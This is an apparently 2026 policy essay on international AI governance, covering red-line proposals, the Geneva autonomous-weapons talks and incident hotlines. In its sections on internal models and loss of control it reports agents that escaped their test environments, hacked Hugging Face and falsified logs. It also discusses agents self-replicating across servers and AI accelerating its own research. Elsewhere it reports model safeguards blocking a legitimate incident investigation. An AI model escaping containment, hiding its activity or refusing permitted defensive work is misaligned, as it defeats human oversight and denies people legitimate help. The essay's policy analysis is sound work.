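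Experts at a private Brookings discussion in late July described the World AI Cooperation Organization as an exercise in optics without clear commitments, and said its founders included no Western countries and few African ones. The claim about Africa looks mistaken, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders. Three of the seven later signatories are also African. The criticism about commitments is more serious, because a government that joins to get computing power or training needs to know how much it will receive and when.

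Some experts thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, an advantage over a subscription that a foreign government can cut off. But participants saw Chinese companies becoming less open under commercial pressure, so future models may not be free.

At the AI for Good summit in July, a Chinese government research academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. This could help a country with no evaluators. But if that country used Chinese tools to test Chinese models, it would be relying on a foreign supplier to assess that supplier's own products. The South Centre's warning about dependence on outside help applies to help from China as well.

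### Does this conflict with safety?

Development and safety priorities conflict less than they first appear to, because the ability to evaluate AI is a form of capacity. The South Centre told the Global Dialogue that progress depends partly on building institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems. The Group of 77 and the five civil society coalitions all included regulators among the bodies they want to strengthen.

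If a regulator in Ethiopia tested an imported medical chatbot in Amharic, its staff would learn how to design a test, read a developer's safety report and record a failure so that others can learn from it. They could later read a British evaluation of a frontier model and tell their minister whether the findings are a cause for concern. This need not be expensive. At $100,000 per person per year, a $23 million share of Guterres's fund would pay 20 evaluators for more than a decade.

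Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes specialist biologists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation. Practice with medical chatbots is poor preparation for this work. Most countries will never run such tests, and they do not need to if they can judge the results of those who do.

Some groups in the Global South already want both kinds of protection. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asked for financing and a roadmap for capacity-building. The Alliance also helped write the civil society report, whose proposed red lines include AI that increases the threat from weapons of mass destruction. At a workshop after the July session, participants discussed commitments ranging from red lines to "a principle of controllability", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global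 Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Abungu makes the case to these countries directly in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*.

People who want frontier risk to lead the agenda can reply that attention and money are limited, even if the aims are compatible. In July the discussions on safety and on human rights took place at the same time, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between them. Money in a capacity-building fund may go mostly to hardware unless donors reserve some for evaluation, because a minister can show off a new data centre more easily than a testing unit. Training regulators also takes years, during which frontier models will keep improving.

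There is also disagreement about how much rules should vary between countries. The South Centre wants "interoperability, not uniformity", with room for each government to adapt rules to its own conditions. That works well for a loan-scoring tool, because a lax rule in one country mostly harms people there, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic would expose every country to the risks allowed by the most permissive one. The South Centre left some room for compromise in its April submission, where it asked the Dialogue to look for common baselines on AI, especially on safety and trust.

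## The case for binding limits, and the record of the Geneva weapons talks

A shared baseline does little good if developers can ignore it. People who want binding limits on frontier AI accept that dialogues, summits and common tests are useful, but they do not expect these to stop a company or an army determined to go ahead. A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor that releases a similar one. A law that stopped both companies at the same point would remove that pressure. Because the companies may be in different countries, the law would have to be international.

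OpenAI signed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024, but two years later its agents escaped from their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face. A treaty might not have prevented this, since the company does not seem to have intended it. But a binding rule could have required OpenAI to show an outside inspector how it would contain the agents before it ran them.

*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* makes a similar argument about accidents in general. It is an account of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, which The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, held in London in December 2025. The paper warns that a duty to report incidents, without enforcement, documents them faster but does not prevent them. It recommends minimum legal duties for every company involved in a system, from the developer to the business that installs it. The participants did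 not all endorse these ideas.

### What the red lines would prohibit

The best-known proposal for binding limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The Future Society organised it with the French Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its more than 200 prominent signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not opened negotiations on such an agreement.

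Ressa and Bengio have since become co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, where they can report on how dangerous frontier systems are but cannot ask for the treaty they support.

A red line is a ban that applies whatever the benefits of crossing it. The call does not specify where the lines should be, which probably made it easier to sign. Some of the examples in the campaign's notes concern uses of AI: letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring, mass surveillance, and passing off an AI system as a person. The others concern capabilities. Developers would be barred from deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction and from releasing hacking agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. They would also be barred from building systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human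 authorisation, or that nobody could shut down immediately if they escaped control.

Bans on uses are easier to write into law than limits on capabilities. If a police force scores citizens on their social behaviour, a court can establish that it happened. A ban on help with biological weapons needs a capability threshold, because any model that can teach undergraduate biology helps a little. Negotiators would have to agree on the test, who runs it and the limit.

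Under the campaign's proposal, a treaty would set the limits, and national regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that companies everywhere complied. Most enforcement would therefore fall to the governments of the countries where developers are based. If the US government decided not to act against an American company, the technical body could say so publicly, but the United States could veto any Security Council attempt to force it to act.

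The Future Society sees incident monitoring as the complement to binding limits, because records of real failures would help governments decide where to set those limits and notice when someone has crossed them.

Some governments have seen binding limits as a threat. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that AI safety met a fair amount of resistance when diplomats negotiated the Global Digital Compact in 2024. Some developing countries suspected it would become another nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which the states that already have a technology keep it and the others promise not to get it. Dwan thinks this attitude is changing and that governments increasingly agree on the need to discuss safety. A treaty that restricted only newcomers would quickly revive the suspicion.

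### The weapons talks from 2013 to September 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have already spent 13 years discussing one of the campaign's red lines, autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. Remote-controlled drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

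In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention dates from 1980 and has separate protocols for different weapons, such as blinding lasers. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a review conference then replaced these meetings with a formal group of government experts.

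By the next review conference, in December 2021, dozens of countries wanted a ban, but Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that the conference only let the expert group continue, with no concrete goal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage.

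In October 2023 António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A month later 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject and five voted against, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. The parties to the weapons convention then gave the expert group a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), meaning a list of what a treaty or some weaker document might contain. The group had ten days a year for the work and three years to finish it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

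The convention's parties gave little time to anything else in 2025. Their annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The experts spent much of their time on what human control should mean. Many delegations, including Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, supported a requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was a new term that the laws of war do not require. The American objection was legally defensible, but states negotiate new rules to require things that existing ones do not.

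By March 2026, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had admitted to reporters that the 2026 deadline for a treaty would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint. Guterres and the ICRC president still renewed their call in August. They described the November review conference as the clearest available path to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

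The expert group finished its report on the night of 4 to 5 September. On the afternoon of 4 September, diplomats still doubted that the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). But the report described what an autonomous weapon is and affirmed that armies need human control and judgment to comply with international law.

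The final text involved major concessions, however. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists provisions that Russia, the United States and others weakened or removed. The text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

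These cuts are a bad sign for anyone who hopes to negotiate limits on frontier AI in the same way. A rule that covers only the use of a weapon does not govern laboratory work, and some of the worst dangers of frontier models arise in the laboratory. Traceability would let an investigator work out afterwards whether a person or a machine chose the target.

### How the consensus rule turned "negotiate" into "elaborate"

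The seven states that wanted treaty negotiations were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Their plan left the content of the rules open but asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The text the conference adopted on 21 November had a different task, a later deadline and no settled legal status.

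| Text | What states would do | Time allowed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Binding |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | 30 days of talks, ending in 2028 | Binding |
| United States, November 2026 | Discuss guidelines | Five years | Voluntary |
| Adopted on 21 November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Two years | Undecided |

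The text began to weaken before the conference opened. Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible, knew that a single objection at the weapons convention could block the plan, and his draft gave negotiators an extra year. It still called for a protocol, which a majority of states plainly wanted. In the General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 states backed negotiations and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

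Russia could block discussion of the proposal without arguing against it, because a conference that works by consensus also has to agree on its own agenda. On the eve of the meeting, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to observer organisations such as the European Union taking the floor. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions of the conference, which had only five days.

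The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. A two-year process that left the legal outcome open started to look like a reasonable midpoint, although it was much closer to Washington's position than to that of most states.

The remaining dispute was over individual words. The Swiss conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* describes how the participants settled on a substitute. They finished at about 4:30 on Saturday morning.

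The supporters of a treaty gave way because they had more to lose. The expert group's mandate was due to end that year, and without a new decision the talks might have stopped, which would have suited a state that wanted no new rules.

The new mandate has the same problem, because the experts have to write the instrument by consensus. They may also recommend whether it should be binding. A later meeting of the parties would then have to adopt it, also by consensus. A state that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 will have at least two more chances to object by the end of 2028.

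### Who objected, and how people judged the result

Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The American delegation mentioned the Shenzhen understanding on human control but would not commit to a binding treaty.

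Other governments' positions are less clear. The same account lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of binding rules, but it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Perhaps some of them preferred a voluntary text but would have joined a consensus on a protocol. The account also lists China and Iran among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. China may have given up little by supporting one, because a paper it submitted to the talks in 2022 defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the definition covers only systems that nobody can stop once they have started.

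Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement and told reporters it showed that multilateral diplomacy could produce tangible results even in a divided world. According to InfoCom, one diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. A European diplomat said that the political will to regulate these weapons had never matched the urgency. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, said the outcome amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

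Thöni has a point, because each mandate was somewhat stronger than the last. Governments agreed to "discuss" in 2013, to "formulate" elements in 2023 and to "elaborate" an instrument in 2026. But armies were building the weapons in the meantime. It is uncertain whether any army already uses fully autonomous weapons regularly, because public information often does not show how far a human was involved in an attack.

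### Ways around the consensus rule

Under Article 8 of the weapons convention, a majority of the parties can get around a veto by calling a conference on a new protocol and inviting every state in the world, as Stop Killer Robots points out. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in September that supported moving to negotiations, which would be enough if they all backed a conference. But it is easier to support negotiations that Russia might join than to call a conference against its wishes. The conference would also have to choose its own voting rules, and if it chose consensus again, a single state could still block a protocol.

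States can also write a treaty outside the convention, as Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urges them to do. In 2006 the convention's review conference failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines after five years of work, as Austria complained in the United Nations record of the meeting. Norway then started separate negotiations on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

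Diplomats replied in 2021 that a ban among countries that do not make autonomous weapons would be of little use. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions provide some evidence for both sides. Most countries have joined them, and several large producers stopped exporting the weapons. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both, and several European members have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

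The diplomats' objection is stronger for frontier AI than for landmines, because a treaty without the United States and China would cover almost no frontier developers. A landmine treaty without the great powers still covers more than a hundred armies that might lay mines.

Finally, states can take a blocked text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference in New York, and had done it earlier with a treaty from Geneva.

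### Two Geneva negotiations that ended in treaties

In September 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of about 40 states that also worked by consensus, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Neither the consensus rule nor a weak mandate makes a treaty impossible. In 1984 the Conference instructed its negotiators to work out a chemical weapons convention but excluded the final drafting from their task. They completed the treaty eight years later because the most powerful governments had come to want it.

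The United States and the Soviet Union held the largest stockpiles of chemical weapons. These were expensive and dangerous to store, and their militaries had other ways to win a war. Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, so both superpowers could see the danger of poorer states acquiring such weapons. In 1990 they agreed to destroy most of what they had. The multilateral talks in Geneva extended to other countries a ban that the two main owners had largely accepted.

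They also had something definite to ban and a way to check it. The treaty lists the most important chemicals, factories declare them, and inspectors can visit a plant, take samples and compare the quantities with the records. Chemical plants are large, and their stocks can be weighed. But a drone that needs human approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting, which a soldier can change after an inspection.

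The nuclear test ban was even simpler to verify, because seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent and other instruments can pick up the radioactive gas it releases. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament worked on the treaty from 1994 and had a nearly complete text by the summer of 1996.

India then blocked the test-ban treaty, objecting that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any date and that the treaty would require India's ratification to take effect. Australia took the text to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

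The vote saved the text, but the negotiators had required 44 named states with nuclear reactors to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Any one of them could therefore block it, much as any state could block consensus during the negotiations. Of the 44, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force.

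Even so, the treaty has probably changed behaviour. North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test from 1999 to 2025. But the five recognised nuclear powers had already carried out about 2,000 tests between them and could learn much of what they needed from computers, so they lost little by stopping, and the halt hindered countries that wanted to catch up.

This suggests which AI red lines have the best chance of being adopted. A ban on AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons resembles the chemical weapons case, since both the United States and China would be safer if nobody had such a system. The two governments have already agreed on human control over nuclear launches. A ban on self-improving systems would be much harder to get because, as with autonomous weapons, leading developers expect the technology to keep them ahead. The campaign's red lines might therefore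 fare better as separate agreements than in one treaty, which would fail if a major power rejected a single item.

### The reply from those who prefer voluntary steps

Governments that prefer voluntary steps argue that a treaty on a fast-changing technology may be out of date by the time they sign it. A good example is the 1899 Hague peace conference's ban on projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and let the wind carry it, so its lawyers could argue that no projectile was involved.

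An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way. If diplomats had written one in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, it might have regulated a model's answers to users. It would probably have been no use for regulating a swarm of agents that coordinate through a message board. Voluntary guidelines are easier to revise, do not need parliaments to ratify them, and may keep American officials in the talks.

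Enforcement is the other difficulty. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. She was arguing for quick action, but this is also a reason to doubt that a ban would hold. Some governments also argue that a new treaty would mostly repeat existing duties, because the laws of war already apply to every weapon and commanders remain responsible for what they use. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, where no comparable body of international law exists.

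The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a way to keep a treaty from becoming obsolete. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including ones not yet invented, and lists the substances that inspectors monitor in annexes that members can update more easily than the treaty itself. After Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Britain in 2018, members added that family of chemicals to the annexes within two years. An AI treaty could similarly ban a result, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and leave the tests to a technical body. That body would need to decide by majority, as the chemical weapons organisation's executive council can with a two-thirds vote.

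The convention also shows the limits of enforcement. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again after joining. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation that was identifying those responsible. Still, inspectors had removed and destroyed most of Syria's declared stockpile by then, which voluntary guidelines are unlikely to have achieved.

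The weapons talks offer little support for the claim that voluntary steps are faster. The United States wanted five years to discuss optional guidelines, while the seven states wanted 25 days to negotiate a binding protocol. The seven states' timetable may have been too optimistic, but a government worried about rules becoming obsolete has little reason to spend five years discussing guidelines.

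## What a forum on frontier risk would have to cover

Whether governments want a treaty or guidelines on frontier AI, they have to decide which subjects to cover. These include capability thresholds, tests before release, models that companies use internally, loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, open-weight models, AI that speeds up AI research, military use, and incident alerts. A forum that took up only the easiest of these could still do some good, but others would have to address most of the danger.

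Diplomats know about some of the gaps. In February 2026 ambassadors, officials and outside experts met in New York to plan for the Global Dialogue. According to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they saw a major gap in the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods. Jihoon Cha, one of the meeting's hosts, will co-chair the Dialogue's second session, so at least one of that session's planners has heard this concern.

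### Capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, governments would have to choose an ability, a test for it, the score that counts as dangerous, and what a developer must do if a model reaches that score. They have made the most progress with a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact. A Chinese framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same figure.

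The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, although it is encouraging that two such different governments chose similar thresholds. Suppose one company needed 10²⁶ calculations to train a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a year later a competitor with better methods needed half as many. The second model would be just as dangerous but would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

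A threshold based on the ability itself would cover both models. But only the developer can test an unreleased model or let someone else test it. Outsiders can more easily estimate how much computing a model used, because a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long.

According to Digital Watch, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the 2025 meeting in Geneva that thresholds matter most for risks that may appear so quickly, and on such a scale, that nobody can act once the harm is visible. He saw growing agreement that biological risks, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI research fit this description. The Global Dialogue could discuss thresholds for all three under its topic of safe AI, but neither its mandate nor the published plans for the Geneva AI Summit mention them.

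### Testing before release

Testing a model protects people only if a bad result leads to action. Governments would have to decide who may delay a release, for how long and on what evidence. They would also have to decide who runs the tests, because a company's own staff know its model best but have an obvious reason to find it safe.

In the United States, companies will probably do most of this work. Lee and Hedlin draw this conclusion from a White House agreement on superintelligence in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, and wonder whether any public agency would have enough computing power to check the results. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. But American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one. If CAISI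 had spent its whole budget on those 59 models, it would have had about $250,000 for each.

China's internet regulator recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. Lee and Hedlin point out that China still has no central AI safety institute to carry out or judge this work.

Bessent wants the US-China AI dialogue of 2026 to cover checks before release, but China's public summary did not list the subject, according to EconoTimes. In Geneva in July, many speakers asked for independent tests, but the co-chairs did not include such tests in their four areas of convergence.

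### Models used inside a company before release

A model can do harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, and the model that entered an Australian health service was in internal training and evaluation. A rule that took effect only at release would have come too late to cover either incident.

A forum would mainly have to decide when a developer's duties begin. They could begin when training passes a set amount of computing, when a model first gets internet access, or when staff start to rely on it for their own work. Internet access matters most to other countries, since a model that cannot reach their networks cannot break into them. But it would not be enough as the only trigger, because the Hugging Face agents broke out of environments meant to contain them.

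Companies hold almost all the information about their unreleased models, and a government can hardly demand tests of a model it has never heard of. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a fuller version of Lee and Hedlin's essay, reports that Chinese authorities have sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss a possible limit on releasing the most advanced models. The authorities at least learn from such visits which models exist. None of the Geneva formats explicitly mentions unreleased models, although the Global Dialogue's topic of transparency and accountability is broad enough to include them.

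### Loss of control

Governments are less dismissive of runaway AI than they were in 2024, when Chinese officials reportedly treated American concerns about it as academic. The GCSP article notes that the worry now appears in national threat assessments, and that a Chinese regulator and an American legislator would both recognise it.

A forum would have to agree on which behaviour counts as an early warning. One good candidate is an agent hiding its activity. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents at Hugging Face tried to do this by falsifying logs.

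The forum would also have to work out who can stop an agent that is running in several countries at once. If an American company's agent copied itself onto rented servers in Singapore and Frankfurt, the company could ask the servers' owners to switch them off but could not force them to. No single party would have all the information about the agent. The developer would have its instructions and perhaps a record of its reasoning, the server owners would know where it was running, and the victims would know what it had touched.

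Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents as a topic for the US-China dialogue. The subject fits under safety or human oversight at the Global Dialogue. The weapons talks cover human control only for machines that select and attack targets.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

In May 2026, Bessent promised a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. To write it, officials would have to decide which models need protection from theft, which customers a company must check, and what companies should tell each other about the attackers they find.

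The last of these is especially awkward for cyberattacks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A Chinese or American company that reported a hacking group might discover that the group worked for its own government.

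Biological weapons should be easier to discuss, since a government has little to gain from a pathogen that could spread back to its own population. But different people hold the evidence that someone is using AI to develop one. An AI company can see that a customer keeps asking about a virus, a biologist can judge whether the answers are dangerous, and a security service may know who the customer is. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members also meet in Geneva, bans the weapons but has no inspectors.

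Brian Tse suggested at the 2025 Geneva meeting that developers could give defenders early access to a new model so that they can prepare before attackers get it. The Global Dialogue could take up proposals like this, because its mandate excludes military AI but not crime or terrorism.

### Open-weight models

Governments have to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model before it is released, because nobody can take back the copies. They could require developers to withhold the weights of models above some capability threshold, or to delay release until defenders have had time to fix the security flaws the model can find. After release, there is no central record of how people use the model, since they can modify it and run it on their own machines.

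Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it came under attack. It first tried to analyse the evidence with frontier models run by outside companies, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigation from an attack and blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a free Chinese model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Companies could offer verified defenders a version of their models with looser safeguards. That would help a firm that had signed up in advance, but a victim that first applied during an attack might have to wait.

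Open models are one of the few items here that the General Assembly listed as topics for the Global Dialogue, though it did not mention their risks. A co-chair who wanted a threshold above which developers withhold a model's weights would meet resistance from developing countries that depend on free models, and probably from China, whose companies supply many of them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

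If AI systems did most of a company's research, the company might pass from one capability threshold to the next within weeks. The Global Dialogue meets once a year, so governments would have to decide in advance what should happen when research speeds up sharply. They could ask developers to report how much of their research AI does, to limit the computing power they use for it, or to stop some of it.

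Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the last of these. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. Their plan would do the most to slow a runaway acceleration, but it would also require the most from governments and companies.

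*The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes several leaders, including Ireland's president, warning the final plenary in Geneva that top companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The leaders argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to keep AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. They may be right about legitimacy, but the UN cannot see how much of a company's research is automated, and even the company may find that hard to measure.

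### Military use

In 2026 an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN investigation that NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) summarises. An analyst with a US special operations command used a chatbot to review intelligence on the ship, which was in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

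The case falls outside both UN forums in Geneva. Resolution 79/325 keeps military AI out of the Global Dialogue, and the other forum covers only autonomous weapons, which a chatbot that summarises intelligence is not. A rule requiring human control would not have prevented the mistake, because people wrote the report, planned the operation and cancelled it. An army would need a different rule, for example that nobody may act on a claim from an AI system until someone has checked the original source.

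The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes other limits, proposed by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and to protect energy, finance and healthcare.

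Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Such a definition would have been useful in November, when Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two different ways. Armed forces hold nearly all the relevant information and keep most of it secret, so a meeting open to 193 states is a poor place to discuss the details.

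### Incident alerts

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline for AI accidents less than three weeks after the 2024 Geneva talks. The US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 but have said little in public about how it will work. They would have to define an incident, staff the line, set deadlines and agree on what the receiver does with a warning.

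**What counts as an incident.** The OECD runs a public monitor of AI news that separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where there is a credible risk of harm. The distinction is sensible, but the hazard category can be so broad that a hotline covering all of it would be in constant use. OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) classifies news coverage of the planned talks as a hazard because the articles discussed what might go wrong.

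By contrast, the American proposal in September covered only incidents serious enough to count as national security events, Stanciuc reports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that shut down a hospital would meet all three tests, while one that read some unpublished statistics would meet only Triolo's.

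Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers the most detailed definition. Its proposed channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Attacks clearly attributable to a state would go through other channels. This division is reasonable once investigators know who was responsible, but at first they often don't. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* notes that Hugging Face did not know who had broken in until OpenAI came forward. The channel would therefore have to accept warnings about events that later turn out to be attacks.

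A forum on frontier risk would have to settle who answers when one government contacts another. The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) says the centers are open around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks Washington and Beijing could follow this model as long as they avoid its limitations.

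The person on duty would have to understand the message as well as receive it. The Treasury leads the dialogue on the American side, and few Treasury officials can judge from a server log whether an agent is still active. Triolo expects the line will need its own technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. That would be difficult in China, where several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. According to Delo, many of the country's best technical experts work at private research institutes, which have no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs.

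Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". That warning applies closely to the September agreement.

The staff would also need information to report, and Triolo points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to tell them about serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin find no such duty in US federal law, and two bills that might create one have stalled in Congress. The White House agreement does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for companies to report AI incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator. For now, an American official could report an incident only if the company had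 chosen to disclose it or the government had learned of it another way.

A forum on frontier risk would have to cover how fast governments respond to each other. The existing military hotline between the United States and China is slow by design. Under a 2008 agreement, one side requests a call between senior officials and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, though they can talk sooner. Calls sometimes go unanswered. Fortune (2023) quotes Kristen Gunness, a policy analyst, on an American call during an incident in March 2009: "No one answered. It just rang."

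Forty-eight hours would be far too long for some AI incidents. Sisson and Jiang describe cases in which a government would have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Jiang also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can step in. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A smaller breach could wait a day or two. The two governments would also have to agree on when each deadline starts, because a company can take weeks to notice an incident.

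A forum on frontier risk would have to cover how a country responds when it receives a notice from another. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack. He used the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication.

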